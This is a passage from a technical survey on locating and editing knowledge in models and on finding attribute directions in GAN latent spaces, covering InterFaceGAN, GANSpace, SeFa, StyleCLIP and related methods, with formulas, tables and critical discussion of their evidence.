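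Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the inference more directly on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads (the parallel parts of its attention layers). With a standard edit, the 16 heads that best predicted whether an answer was truthful beat random sets of 16 at making the model truthful. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well, so the advantage of the original 16 had come from the weakness of the standard edit. Of 24 heads chosen at random and edited one at a time, five matched the effect of fine-tuning, though none of those five predicted truthfulness well.

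Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the correlation across layers between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but 0.33 in another, Dream. These figures compare layers, not individual facts, so even the high one is compatible with Hase's result. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that the traced layer can depend on wording. Tracing located the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three prompts was used. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes choosing layers from gradients instead. Tracing is still used, for example in *Moir* (2026). In a model that handles both images and text, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that traced layers did better than a crude default, the last three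 layers, on four of five measures.

The location of an edit may matter more when the aim is to remove the old fact as well as change the answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts about athletes' sports in three language models. Choosing components by their effect on the output often worked no better than training the whole model. Editing the MLP layers where information about the athlete's sport first builds up worked better. Those edits held up better when the question became multiple-choice, and when the researchers retrained the model on half of the original facts to see whether the other half came back. The experiments in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* only measure what the edited generator draws, so they don't show whether the edit removed the old rule for domes or only overrides it. A similar retraining test would be to train the edited church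 generator on one style of dome and see whether other styles return.

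## Directions that change a named attribute

Researchers can also change a picture without modifying the generator, by moving along a direction in latent space. They add a multiple of a fixed vector n to the latent code z and run the generator on z + αn. A direction carries an attribute, such as smiling, if adding it changes that attribute for most starting codes and changes little else in the picture. A vector fails this definition if it adds a smile to one face but distorts the next, or if it makes every face smile but also makes the faces look younger.

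### Adding and subtracting codes

Radford and colleagues reported early examples in DCGAN. They took the idea from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies closest to the vector for "queen". From a set of generated faces they picked smiling women, neutral women and neutral men, and computed

$$z = \bar{z}_{\text{smiling woman}} - \bar{z}_{\text{neutral woman}} + \bar{z}_{\text{neutral man}}$$

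The generator turned the result into a smiling man. The same arithmetic on the pixels gave only a noisy overlap of misaligned faces.

The bars in the formula stand for averages over three codes. Results were unstable with a single code per group, which may be because the combined code lies farther from the origin than nearly all the codes used in training. If each coordinate of a random code has variance σ², adding or subtracting three independent codes gives coordinates with variance 3σ². An average of three codes has variance σ²/3, so combining three such averages brings the variance back to σ². Averaging also dilutes incidental features of the chosen faces, such as a hat or an odd background.

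Radford and colleagues also made a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right. Adding it to new random codes reliably turned the heads. This is better evidence than the arithmetic because the new codes were not used to make the vector, but it is still only a page of pictures with no count of successes. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the smile calculation on Progressive GAN and used the same method to give a woman a man's brown, curly hair.

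### A boundary in latent space

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, replaced the hand-picked examples with a classifier. Their method, InterFaceGAN, starts from 500,000 random faces made by Progressive GAN. The classifier, trained on a collection of labelled celebrity photographs called CelebA, scores each face for smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. It also locates the eyes, nose and mouth, whose positions the researchers use to compute whether the head turns left or right.

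For each attribute, they keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, then train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the latent codes of 70% of them. An SVM looks for the flat boundary that separates two groups of points with the widest margin. In the 512-dimensional latent space, this boundary is a hyperplane, and the attribute's direction is the hyperplane's unit normal n, the vector of length 1 perpendicular to it.

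The product nᵀz gives the signed distance of a code from the boundary. InterFaceGAN assumes that an attribute's score f grows in proportion to it:

$$f(G(z)) = \lambda\, n^T z, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(G(z + \alpha n)) = f(G(z)) + \lambda\alpha$$

In the published examples, moving along its own n changed each of the five attributes in both directions. The SVM for pose was trained only on the labels "left" and "right", but moving along its direction rotated the head gradually. Shen and colleagues also labelled 4,000 badly distorted faces by hand and found a direction for picture quality. Moving along it repaired some of the distortions.

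### Is the boundary really flat?

Shen and colleagues tested each boundary on the 6,000 extreme faces they had held back, then on the 480,000 faces with less extreme scores.

| Correctly classified | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently scored faces | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| All other faces | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

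They had trained on extreme faces because the judge makes mistakes on ambiguous ones, such as middle-aged faces. Those mistakes would also lower the accuracy in the second row. A longer paper, *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), offers this explanation for a similar gap in StyleGAN's space Z. But a curved boundary would also produce a gap, and the accuracies alone can't separate the two causes.

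They do give a rough idea of how much the direction accounts for. Suppose that an attribute's score and nᵀz follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. Their signs then agree for a share of codes equal to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

For age, an agreement of 75.3% corresponds to ρ = 0.71, so position along n accounts for about half of the variation in the age score. For pose, the correlation would be 0.95. The extreme faces come from the top and bottom 2% of scores, and even at ρ = 0.71 about 99% of them would lie on the correct side of the boundary. High accuracy on these faces therefore doesn't show that n captures most of the variation in the age score.

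### Why long edits fail

Edits near the boundary usually keep the person recognisable. When Shen and colleagues moved a face more than about 5 units along the gender direction, it no longer looked like the same person. This happens because the generator was trained on almost no codes that far from the boundary. Each code z is drawn from a standard Gaussian, so nᵀz is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for any unit vector n, and fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units from the boundary.

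The limit applies to where the code ends up, not to the length of the step. A face that starts at −2 can move 7 units before it reaches +5. A typical code has a length of about 23, so a step of 5 barely changes its length. The code is unusual because of its position along n. As the steps get larger, the original code makes up less of the sum and different faces approach the same extreme example. Shen and colleagues display this example by feeding n itself to the generator, and they suggest that a curved path might allow longer edits.

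### Holding a second attribute fixed

In Progressive GAN, the directions for age, gender and glasses are not at right angles. The product of two unit normals, n₁ᵀn₂, is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0.38 for age and glasses, 0.49 for age and gender, and 0.52 for gender and glasses. Moving towards "old" thus also moves the code towards "glasses" and "male". To prevent this, Shen and colleagues subtract from n₁ the part that points along n₂:

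$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1^T n_2)\, n_2$$

The new direction n₁′ is perpendicular to n₂, because n₂ᵀn₁′ = n₁ᵀn₂ − n₁ᵀn₂ = 0. For age with glasses held fixed, n₁′ is the age direction minus 0.38 times the glasses direction. A step along n₁′ doesn't change the distance from the glasses boundary, and it changes age by 1 − 0.38² = 0.86 times as much as before.

Removing two attributes from an edit direction requires subtracting its whole projection onto the plane that the two attribute directions span, which here means subtracting 0.17 times the glasses direction and 0.40 times the gender direction. Subtracting them with the original cosines, 0.38 for glasses and 0.49 for gender, would leave a component of −0.25 along glasses because the gender and glasses directions also overlap. The edit would then tend to remove glasses. The table gives the movement towards each attribute for α = 3.

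| Direction | Older | Glasses | Male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.00 | 1.14 | 1.47 |
| Age, glasses held fixed | 2.57 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Age, glasses and gender held fixed | 2.22 | 0 | 0 |

In the published examples, the plain age direction turned a woman's face increasingly male as it aged, and the projected direction largely avoided this.

### Correlations in the data and in the judge

These cosines are close to the correlations between attribute scores across the generated faces. For age and glasses, the correlation is 0.35 and the cosine is 0.38. The correlation is 0.42 for age and gender, and 0.47 for gender and glasses. Shen and colleagues found similar correlations in the training photographs, CelebA-HQ, where older men are more likely to wear glasses. A direction labelled "age" might therefore be better described as representing age as it occurs among these celebrities.

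If the linear formula holds, the scores λ₁n₁ᵀz and λ₂n₂ᵀz have a correlation of exactly n₁ᵀn₂, because perpendicular components of a standard Gaussian code are independent. A generator can then reproduce a correlation between two attributes in its training data only if their directions in Z are not perpendicular. On this account, the overlap between the directions is a property of the generator rather than an error in the SVM.

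The judge is a separate source of bias. It was trained on CelebA, the collection from which CelebA-HQ comes, and may itself give higher age scores to faces with glasses. The SVM's training labels would then already mix the two attributes, and scoring the edited faces with the same judge would not expose the mistake. A judge trained on photos in which age and glasses are uncorrelated would make a better check.

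Projection solves only part of this problem, because it removes overlap only with attributes that the researcher has thought of and has labels for. In one example, the person's hair still merged into the background with age and glasses held fixed, and Shen and colleagues suggest adding a direction for the background. Projection also can't determine which correlated features belong to the attribute. Most people would want an "age" edit to add wrinkles but not glasses, although both are correlated with age.

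A more basic limit is that projection controls distances in latent space, which may not match changes in the picture. Shen and colleagues edited 2,000 faces and scored them again. In Progressive GAN, the plain age direction raised the age score by 0.50 and the score for "male" by 0.35, but raised the glasses score by only 0.08, even though the cosine between the age and glasses directions is 0.38. In StyleGAN's space W, those two directions are almost perpendicular, yet the age direction raised the glasses score by 0.20. Projection is useless there because it has almost nothing to subtract. StyleGAN seems to have learned an age direction that includes glasses despite being nearly perpendicular to the direction for glasses alone. The two generators were trained on different photographs, so the comparison isn't exact, but a cosine near zero doesn't guarantee an edit without side effects.

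The cosine between two attribute directions is also the same in either order, so it can't capture cases where changing one attribute affects the other more than the reverse. In Progressive GAN, adding glasses raised the age score considerably, but making faces older hardly raised the glasses score. This may be because few of the generated faces wear glasses, so most could move some way towards glasses before any appeared, whereas age changes gradually.

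To check whether edits also changed a face's identity, Shen and colleagues used a face-recognition network to compare faces before and after editing, scoring the difference in identity from 0 to 1. In Progressive GAN, the difference was 0.24 for smiles, 0.53 for age and 0.61 for gender. The smile direction comes closest to changing only the smile, though some change of identity is hard to avoid when a face changes gender or ages by decades.

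### Camera movements and colours

Some researchers dispense with labels altogether and name the directions afterwards, while others replace the classifier with a different source of supervision. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, used ordinary image-editing operations. They looked for the vector w that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\big[\,\lVert G(z + \alpha w) - \text{edit}(G(z), \alpha) \rVert^2\,\big]$$

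For a zoom direction, for example, the edit crops and enlarges the centre of a generated picture. When the edit shifts a picture sideways, it leaves part of the frame empty. The loss ignores that part, so the generator has to fill it in. Training used 20,000 latent codes. In BigGAN, a single vector applied to all 1,000 image categories.

As the input moves along such a vector, the generator redraws the scene to suit the edit. When a daisy moved down, sky appeared above it, and when it moved up, grass filled the space below. A brightness direction turned night into day. But each effect had a limit. A Persian cat stopped growing after a certain zoom, and moving along the rotation direction never rotated a pizza. Shifting an image vertically by more than 150 pixels or zooming by more than a factor of eight gave unrealistic pictures.

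Jahanian and colleagues attribute the limits to the training photographs. Their colour direction could turn a red sports car blue but left fire engines red, and almost all the fire engines in ImageNet are red. They also sampled 100 categories for each operation and compared how much an attribute varies in the training photographs with how far the direction could shift it. The correlations were 0.59 for brightness, 0.39 for vertical position, 0.37 for zoom and 0.28 for horizontal position. All four are statistically reliable, but squaring them shows that variety in the training photographs accounts for only 8% to 35% of the differences between categories.

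Jahanian and colleagues found more direct evidence that the training data limit how far a direction can change an image. They retrained a small DCGAN that draws handwritten digits, adding shifted, zoomed and rotated digits to the training set. The digits then kept their shape under larger edits, and training the generator and the direction together improved the results further. The same approach failed on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. StyleGAN is a partial exception to this limit, since a colour direction in its space W produced green faces, which no training photograph contains.

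A network can also compute each small step from the current code, which allows a curved path. In tests, curved paths matched the requested zoom more closely, but straight ones gave more realistic pictures. For these simple operations, a single direction does nearly as well as a path tailored to each starting point.

### Directions from a text prompt

*StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses supervision from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP turns pictures and sentences into vectors, and the vectors for a picture and a fitting caption tend to point the same way. A user can therefore ask for any attribute that a sentence can describe, such as "a mohawk hairstyle".

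One version of StyleCLIP trains a small network for each prompt. The network takes a face's code in W+ and outputs a step suited to that face. Comparing these steps across faces helps test whether a direction works from most starting points. Patashnik and colleagues made this comparison and found average cosines from 0.73 for "purple hair" to 0.84 for "curly hair" and "afro". Two random vectors in a space this large would have a cosine near zero. The network could have produced a different direction for each face, but most were similar, though the penalty on step size and the difficulty of learning individual steps may have encouraged this.

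Another version computes one direction for all pictures. To make cars sportier, it takes CLIP's vectors for "a sports car" and "a car", each averaged over many sentence templates, and uses their normalised difference Δt as the target. It then tests every style channel of StyleGAN2, because S is less entangled than W+. For channel c, it raises and lowers the value by five standard deviations in 100 pictures and records the average change that this makes in CLIP's image vector along Δt:

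$$R_c = \mathbb{E}_s[\Delta i_c \cdot \Delta t], \qquad \Delta s_c = \begin{cases} R_c & \text{if } |R_c| \ge \beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here Δi_c is the change in CLIP's image vector, and Δs is the resulting direction. The channel tests take about four hours but do not depend on the prompt, so a new direction needs no further training. Applying it to a picture takes 72 milliseconds.

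The threshold β sets how strict the edit is. For the prompt "grey hair", a high threshold changed only the colour of the hair. A lower threshold included channels that CLIP associates less strongly with the prompt, and the edit also added wrinkles and changed the shape of the face. Unlike projection, this method lets the user choose how much of a correlation to accept without naming the other attributes. The correlations now come from web captions as well as from the generator's training photographs, and CLIP evidently associates "grey hair" with some other signs of age.

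Some edits can't be made well with a single direction. For "Trump", the shared direction produced blond hair and squinting eyes but not a likeness, and the network that adapts to each face did better. Results also depend on what the generator can produce. StyleCLIP easily turned tigers into lions but had trouble turning them into wolves. In selected pictures comparing edits of gender, grey hair and lipstick, InterFaceGAN's lipstick edit sometimes changed the person's identity, while StyleCLIP changed little besides the intended attribute.

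### Depth, surfaces and light

Depth, unlike a smile, has a value at every pixel. In *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023) looked for an offset d that makes StyleGAN output a depth map of a scene instead of its photograph. If G(w) shows a bedroom, G(w + d) should show the same bedroom with each pixel's brightness indicating its distance. They generated about 2,000 scenes, obtained a depth map for each from an existing depth-estimation network, and adjusted d until G(w + d) matched these maps on average. The search took under two minutes on one graphics processor and did not change the generator's weights. The same offset also worked for other scenes.

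The same procedure found offsets for surface normals (the direction each surface faces), albedo (its colour without the effects of light), shading (the light that falls on it), and the outlines of particular objects such as lamps. StyleGAN's training data included none of these maps. Bhattad and colleagues had no true maps to compare with, so they measured how closely StyleGAN's maps matched those from the networks that had guided the search.

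| Map | StyleGAN | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, average error | 0.102 | 0.124–0.139 |
| Surface normals, average error | 0.083 | 0.050–0.051 |
| Five kinds of object, average IoU | 82.0% | 87.7% |

StyleGAN's lead on depth is less impressive than it looks because its offset was fitted to the same network that served as the standard, an advantage the other networks didn't have. The results for albedo and shading are more convincing. Multiplying a scene's albedo by its shading should reproduce the picture. Bhattad and colleagues searched for the two offsets separately, yet the product of StyleGAN's two maps came closer to the picture than the product of the guiding network's maps, so that accuracy can't have come from the guiding network.

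As a control, they looked for an offset that swaps the left and right halves of a picture, and found none. This shows that offsets can't produce every transformation. But this control is an easy one, because style parameters can't move features across the image. A harder control would be to look for an offset that produces a map with no physical meaning, whose value at each point depends only on what is there.

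The offsets show that StyleGAN contains information about depth, which one fixed change to the styles can make visible. They don't show that StyleGAN uses this information when it generates an ordinary bedroom, though Bhattad and colleagues speculate that it does, since properties like depth would be an efficient way to represent a scene. For now the offsets work only on generated scenes, because existing methods of finding a latent code for a real photograph don't preserve the directions.

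### From layout to colour

StyleGAN feeds its latent code into every layer, so an edit can also be confined to some of them. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, used this to find which layers determine which properties of a scene. They tested the codes at each layer against a broad set of visual concepts and measured how strongly each layer affected the image. The generator had learned to set the spatial layout in its early layers, the objects typical of the kind of room in its middle layers, and the scene's general attributes and colour scheme in its later layers, without labels specifying this order.

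Faces show a similar progression. Shen and colleagues added each InterFaceGAN direction in W to a few of StyleGAN's 18 layers at a time and measured how much the attribute's score rose.

| Layers edited | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0–1 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 2–3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
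| 4–5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 6–7 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 8–17 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Pose depends mainly on the first two layers, as layout does in scenes. Gender depends almost entirely on layers 2 and 3, while age is spread over layers 2 to 7, which fits an attribute made up of face shape, wrinkles and hair. Confining an edit to the relevant layers doesn't necessarily preserve identity much better. The gender edit changed identity by 0.37 when applied only to layers 2 and 3, and by 0.40 when applied to all layers. The last ten layers appear to have no effect in this table only because they mainly control texture, skin colour and background, and none of the five attributes concerns these.

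## Directions found without labels

InterFaceGAN could find a direction for smiling because it used a classifier that scored smiles. The same approach cannot find an attribute that nobody thought of, and it works poorly for attributes that don't divide into two groups, such as hairstyle. Several methods from 2020 and 2021 first find directions using only the generator, and a person then looks at the pictures and names what changed.

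A latent space has infinitely many directions, and most of them change several things at once. Without labels, each method relies on an assumption about what makes a direction meaningful. GANSpace and SeFa find directions that produce large changes. Other methods find directions whose effects are easy to tell apart or independent of one another.

### Directions of greatest variation

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to it, and so on. In *GANSpace* (2020), Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues apply PCA to StyleGAN. They draw a million random codes z, compute w for each with the mapping network, and run PCA on the results, which takes about two minutes. The edited code is w + Vx, where the columns of V are the components and x is a list of slider settings.

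PCA would find nothing in Z, because codes from a standard Gaussian spread equally in every direction. BigGAN has no W, so Härkönen and colleagues run PCA on the activations of its first linear layer and carry each component back to Z. Let $x_{jk}$ be the position of sample j along component k, and $z_j$ the code that produced the sample. The matching direction in Z is

$$u_k = \arg\min_u \sum_j \lVert u\,x_{jk} - z_j \rVert^2$$

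A component often mixes attributes. In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the largest component mainly changes gender, and the next one rotates the head but changes gender too. Applying the rotation component to only the first three layers gives a fairly pure rotation. A much later component changes hair colour when applied only to layers 7 and 8. BigGAN allows similar edits because it also feeds z into its later layers, so a user can change z for only some of them.

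Härkönen and colleagues checked that the order of the components matters. In a cat generator, they held the first eight PCA coordinates fixed and randomised the other 504. The cats kept roughly the same pose and camera angle while their appearance and background varied. Randomising only the first eight did the reverse. Fixing eight random directions instead preserved almost nothing, and the images barely changed when only those eight were randomised. In the face generator, the first 100 components account for 85% of the variance of w, and faces rebuilt from those 100 keep nearly all their overall appearance.

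SeFa, which Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, introduced, doesn't need any samples. The first step that acts on a latent code is usually a matrix multiplication plus a constant, y = Az + b. A step αn in latent space therefore changes y by αAn, whatever the starting code. SeFa looks for the unit vectors that make this change largest:

$$n^* = \arg\max_{n^Tn = 1} \lVert An \rVert^2$$

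Setting the derivative of $n^TA^TAn - \lambda(n^Tn - 1)$ to zero gives $A^TAn = \lambda n$, so the solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^TA$, the directions that this matrix stretches without turning. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ equals the squared length of the change in $y$. In StyleGAN, $A$ converts $w$ into styles, and a user can stack the matrices of several layers to study them together. The calculation takes less than a second.

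A two-by-two case shows both how this works and what can go wrong. Let the first number in y set a person's age and the second the size of their glasses, and let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^TA = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4\\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of AᵀA are 9 and 1, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The table compares a step of length 1 along each eigenvector with steps along two other directions.

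| Direction of step | Change in age | Change in glasses | Length of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), SeFa's top direction | 2.12 | 2.12 | 3.00 |
| (1, −1), SeFa's other direction | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.00 |
| (2, −1) | 1.34 | 0 | 1.34 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

The two directions that change one attribute each are not eigenvectors, so SeFa misses them. SeFa and PCA return only directions at right angles to each other, so neither method could return both of these, which are 143 degrees apart.

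In a Progressive GAN trained on real faces, SeFa's pose direction raised the pose score by 0.51, nearly as much as InterFaceGAN's 0.53. Its gender direction raised the gender score by 0.55 but also raised the age score by 0.46, compared with 0.20 for InterFaceGAN. SeFa found no proper direction for glasses. The scores Shen and Zhou list for its glasses direction are identical to those for its gender direction, with an increase of only 0.09 for glasses. They attribute this to glasses being too small a variation to satisfy SeFa's objective. SeFa did find directions for hair colour, hairstyle and brightness, for which InterFaceGAN had no classifier.

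On BigGAN's first layer, GANSpace finds the same directions that SeFa would, apart from a rescaling of A that SeFa uses in practice. If $n_k$ is an eigenvector of AᵀA with eigenvalue $s_k^2$, and z comes from a standard Gaussian, then PCA on y gives the component $An_k/s_k$, and the regression that carries it back to Z gives $u_k = n_k/s_k$. GANSpace uses a million samples to find these directions, while SeFa would compute them from the layer's weights. The two methods differ more in StyleGAN. *OptGAN* (2022) describes GANSpace as PCA on the latent vectors and SeFa as approximately PCA on the weights. GANSpace thus measures how much w usually varies, while SeFa measures how strongly changes in w affect the styles. In Shen and Zhou's own comparison on StyleGAN faces, users preferred SeFa's edits 59% of the time.

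### How much the picture changes

Both methods examine only the beginning of the generator, so it isn't obvious that they should find directions that matter for the finished picture. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, explain why they do. Let J be the Jacobian of the generator at a code z, a matrix that lists how fast each output value changes with each coordinate of z. A small step δ then changes the output by approximately Jδ, and the squared size of the change is

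$$\lVert G(z + \delta) - G(z) \rVert^2 \approx \delta^T J^TJ\,\delta$$

The matrix JᵀJ, called the metric, measures distances between latent codes by how different their pictures are. The picture changes fastest along the metric's eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. SeFa's AᵀA is the metric of the first layer alone. Wang and Ponce computed the metric for whole generators, using LPIPS instead of raw pixel differences.

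In every GAN Wang and Ponce tested, from DCGAN to StyleGAN2, a few eigenvalues dominated, and the full set spanned five to ten orders of magnitude. Most eigenvectors therefore have almost no visible effect by themselves. Trying directions at random can hide this, because the effect of a random direction is an average over all the eigenvectors. Wang and Ponce show that in n dimensions, the variance in the speed of image change across random directions is only 2/(n + 2) of the variance among the eigenvalues. In BigGAN's 256-dimensional combined space for noise and category, the ratio is less than 1%.

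The metric could in principle be different at every code. To compare two codes, Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors found at one and measured how much they changed the image at the other. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between these effects and the second code's own eigenvalues averaged 0.93 in BigGAN, and was 0.87 to 0.89 in StyleGAN's W and 0.64 to 0.73 in its Z. A direction that strongly affects one image therefore usually strongly affects others, which is why one fixed set of directions can be useful for a whole generator.

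The Jacobian of the generator is the product of the Jacobians of its layers, so how much a direction changes the picture depends on every layer. In a trained BigGAN, the later layers also strongly stretch the directions that the first layers stretch most, rather than cancelling their effect. This agreement disappeared when Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights, so it came from training. Because of it, a method that uses only the first layers can predict which directions will change the picture most.

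The metric also helps explain why angles between directions can mislead. If a component with no visible effect is added to a "zoom" direction, the resulting vector still zooms, but less for a step of the same length. Two vectors can therefore be at a wide angle to each other and have the same effect. InterFaceGAN's age direction in W was almost perpendicular to its glasses direction, yet moving along it also added glasses.

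The fastest changes in this geometry need not be ones people have words for. Wang and Ponce tested whether they are, using 185 online participants and four generators. Participants saw five pictures changed along the same direction and described what the changes had in common. Each direction was one of the top ten eigenvectors, one of the bottom ten, or a random vector at right angles to the top 15.

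| Direction | Participants who saw a change | Consistency across pictures (1–9) | Difficulty of describing it (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 93.5% | 6.72 | 4.91 |
| Random, outside the top 15 | 89.8% | 6.42 | 4.82 |
| Bottom ten | 48.5% | 6.12 | 5.69 |

The top eigenvectors needed steps five to ten times smaller than the random directions to produce their effects, and participants judged those effects slightly more consistent but no easier to describe. The metric can exclude directions that do nothing visible and rank the rest by strength, but it doesn't identify attributes. For example, glasses matter a great deal to a viewer even though they cover a small part of a face, and a change of background may cover half the picture and have no name.

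PCA also can't reliably separate two attributes that contribute equally to the spread, because any two perpendicular directions in their plane fit equally well. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled. Replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coordinates instead of uncorrelated ones, improved the edits. But independence alone isn't enough, since Härkönen and colleagues had already measured their principal coordinates in StyleGAN2 as nearly independent, and the same components still mixed attributes in the pictures.

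### Directions that a network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, assume that if each direction changes one thing, anyone who compares the images before and after a change should be able to tell which direction produced it. They keep the generator's weights fixed and train a matrix A, whose K columns are the directions, together with a second network R that predicts which direction was used from the two images.

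Each training step draws a code z, a direction number k and a distance ε between −6 and 6. The network R receives the pictures from z and from $z + \varepsilon a_k$, where $a_k$ is column k of A, and outputs guesses $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{\varepsilon}$. Training adjusts both A and R to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\big[\,L_{cl}(k, \hat{k}) + 0.25\,|\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}|\,\big]$$

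where $L_{cl}$ penalises wrong guesses of the direction. The game is easier to win if the directions in A have distinct effects, so the directions move apart as R improves. The term for distance prevents a kind of cheating. Without it, a direction can send every code to the same picture, which is trivial to recognise and useless for editing. The columns of A also need a fixed length, because very long steps produce the same kind of collapse.

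Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision then judged every direction, using ten starting codes for each direction. A direction counted as interpretable if it worked consistently and changed a single factor that was easy to interpret. For comparison, they also judged random directions and the coordinate axes of Z.

| Generator | R's accuracy: random | Axes | Trained | Interpretable: random | Axes | Trained |
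|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46% | 48% | 88% | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Anime faces | 85% | 89% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 60% | 82% | 90% | 29% | 22% | 30% |
| BigGAN | 76% | 66% | 85% | 19% | 66% | 69% |

Training worked well for digits, where one direction gradually stopped changing which digit appeared and came to control only stroke thickness. But for Progressive GAN's faces, R recognised far more of the trained directions than of the random ones, while people found the two sets equally interpretable. A network can recognise a change from a combination of features that has no simple name.

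The share of directions that people can interpret also depends on how many directions there are. With 15 directions in BigGAN, R was right 99% of the time, but people could interpret only 30% of the directions. With 120, R's accuracy fell to 85% and the interpretable share rose to 69%. Voynov and Babenko suggest that 15 directions are easy to tell apart even if each one changes several things, and that adding more makes each direction more specific but produces some duplicates.

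BigGAN's coordinate axes did almost as well as the trained directions, even though a Gaussian has no preferred axes. This is because some coordinates of BigGAN's code feed directly into later layers, so rotating the code would change what the network computes. The interpretable axes changed mostly colours and textures, while nearly all the interpretable random directions changed geometry, always by zooming. Training therefore increased variety more than interpretability. Of the interpretable trained directions, 45% affected geometry, 35% texture and 20% colour.

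The best-known result is a BigGAN direction, found without labelled backgrounds, that turns the background white and leaves the main object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used it to produce unlimited training data for a segmentation network. They generated pictures, moved each one along the direction, and marked every pixel with a brightness below 0.95 as part of the object. They discarded outlines that covered less than 5% or more than half of the picture, then trained the network on the rest. On ECSSD, a standard set of real photographs, the network's average error per pixel was 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was competitive with other methods that use labels for whole pictures only. This is stronger evidence of what the direction does than a gallery of edits, because a direction that often damaged the object or left the background in place would have produced a poor training set.

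Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, keep the idea of distinguishable effects but do without the guessing network. They apply K edits to each of N codes and record how each edit changes the activations at a chosen layer of the generator. Call this change $f_i^k$ for code i and edit k. Contrastive learning, a technique that pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart, then minimises

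$$\ell_i^k = -\log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} \exp\big(\text{sim}(f_i^k, f_j^k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{l \ne k} \exp\big(\text{sim}(f_i^k, f_j^l)/\tau\big)}$$

Here sim is the cosine between two changes, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar ones. The numerator grows when an edit has the same effect on different pictures, and the denominator grows when different edits have similar effects. The objective therefore includes consistency across pictures, which Voynov and Babenko's raters had to check afterwards.

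Yüksel and colleagues used their method, LatentCLR, to train 32 edits on one BigGAN category, a songbird called the bulbul, in about 20 minutes. Many of the edits also worked on other categories. For example, the edit that makes the bird settle on a branch also makes a bulldog sit or stand. On StyleGAN2 faces, the results were close to those of the older methods. Moving away from "smile" lowered the average smile score from 0.74 to 0.11 with LatentCLR, 0.05 with GANSpace and 0.50 with SeFa.

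### Directions that do not interfere

Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, ask for something more specific: the effect of changing one coordinate shouldn't depend on the values of the others. For a single output value G, the second derivative

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial z_i\,\partial z_j}$$

measures how much the effect of $z_i$ changes as $z_j$ changes. The penalty is the sum of the squares of all these derivatives with i ≠ j, and for a whole picture or layer it takes the largest such sum over the output values.

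Computing every second derivative would be slow, but there is a shortcut. If v is a random vector whose entries are each 1 or −1, then

$$\text{Var}_v(v^THv) = 2\sum_{i \ne j} H_{ij}^2, \qquad v^THv \approx \frac{G(z + \epsilon v) - 2G(z) + G(z - \epsilon v)}{\epsilon^2}$$

In practice, two random vectors are enough for each estimate. For example, if $G = z_1z_2$, the only mixed derivative is $H_{12} = H_{21} = 1$, so the penalty is 2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees to $a = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ turns the function into $(a^2 - b^2)/2$, and the penalty becomes zero. Unlike the original GAN objective, the penalty can therefore be lower on one set of axes than on another. But if $G$ were linear, every second derivative would be zero on any axes, and so would the penalty.

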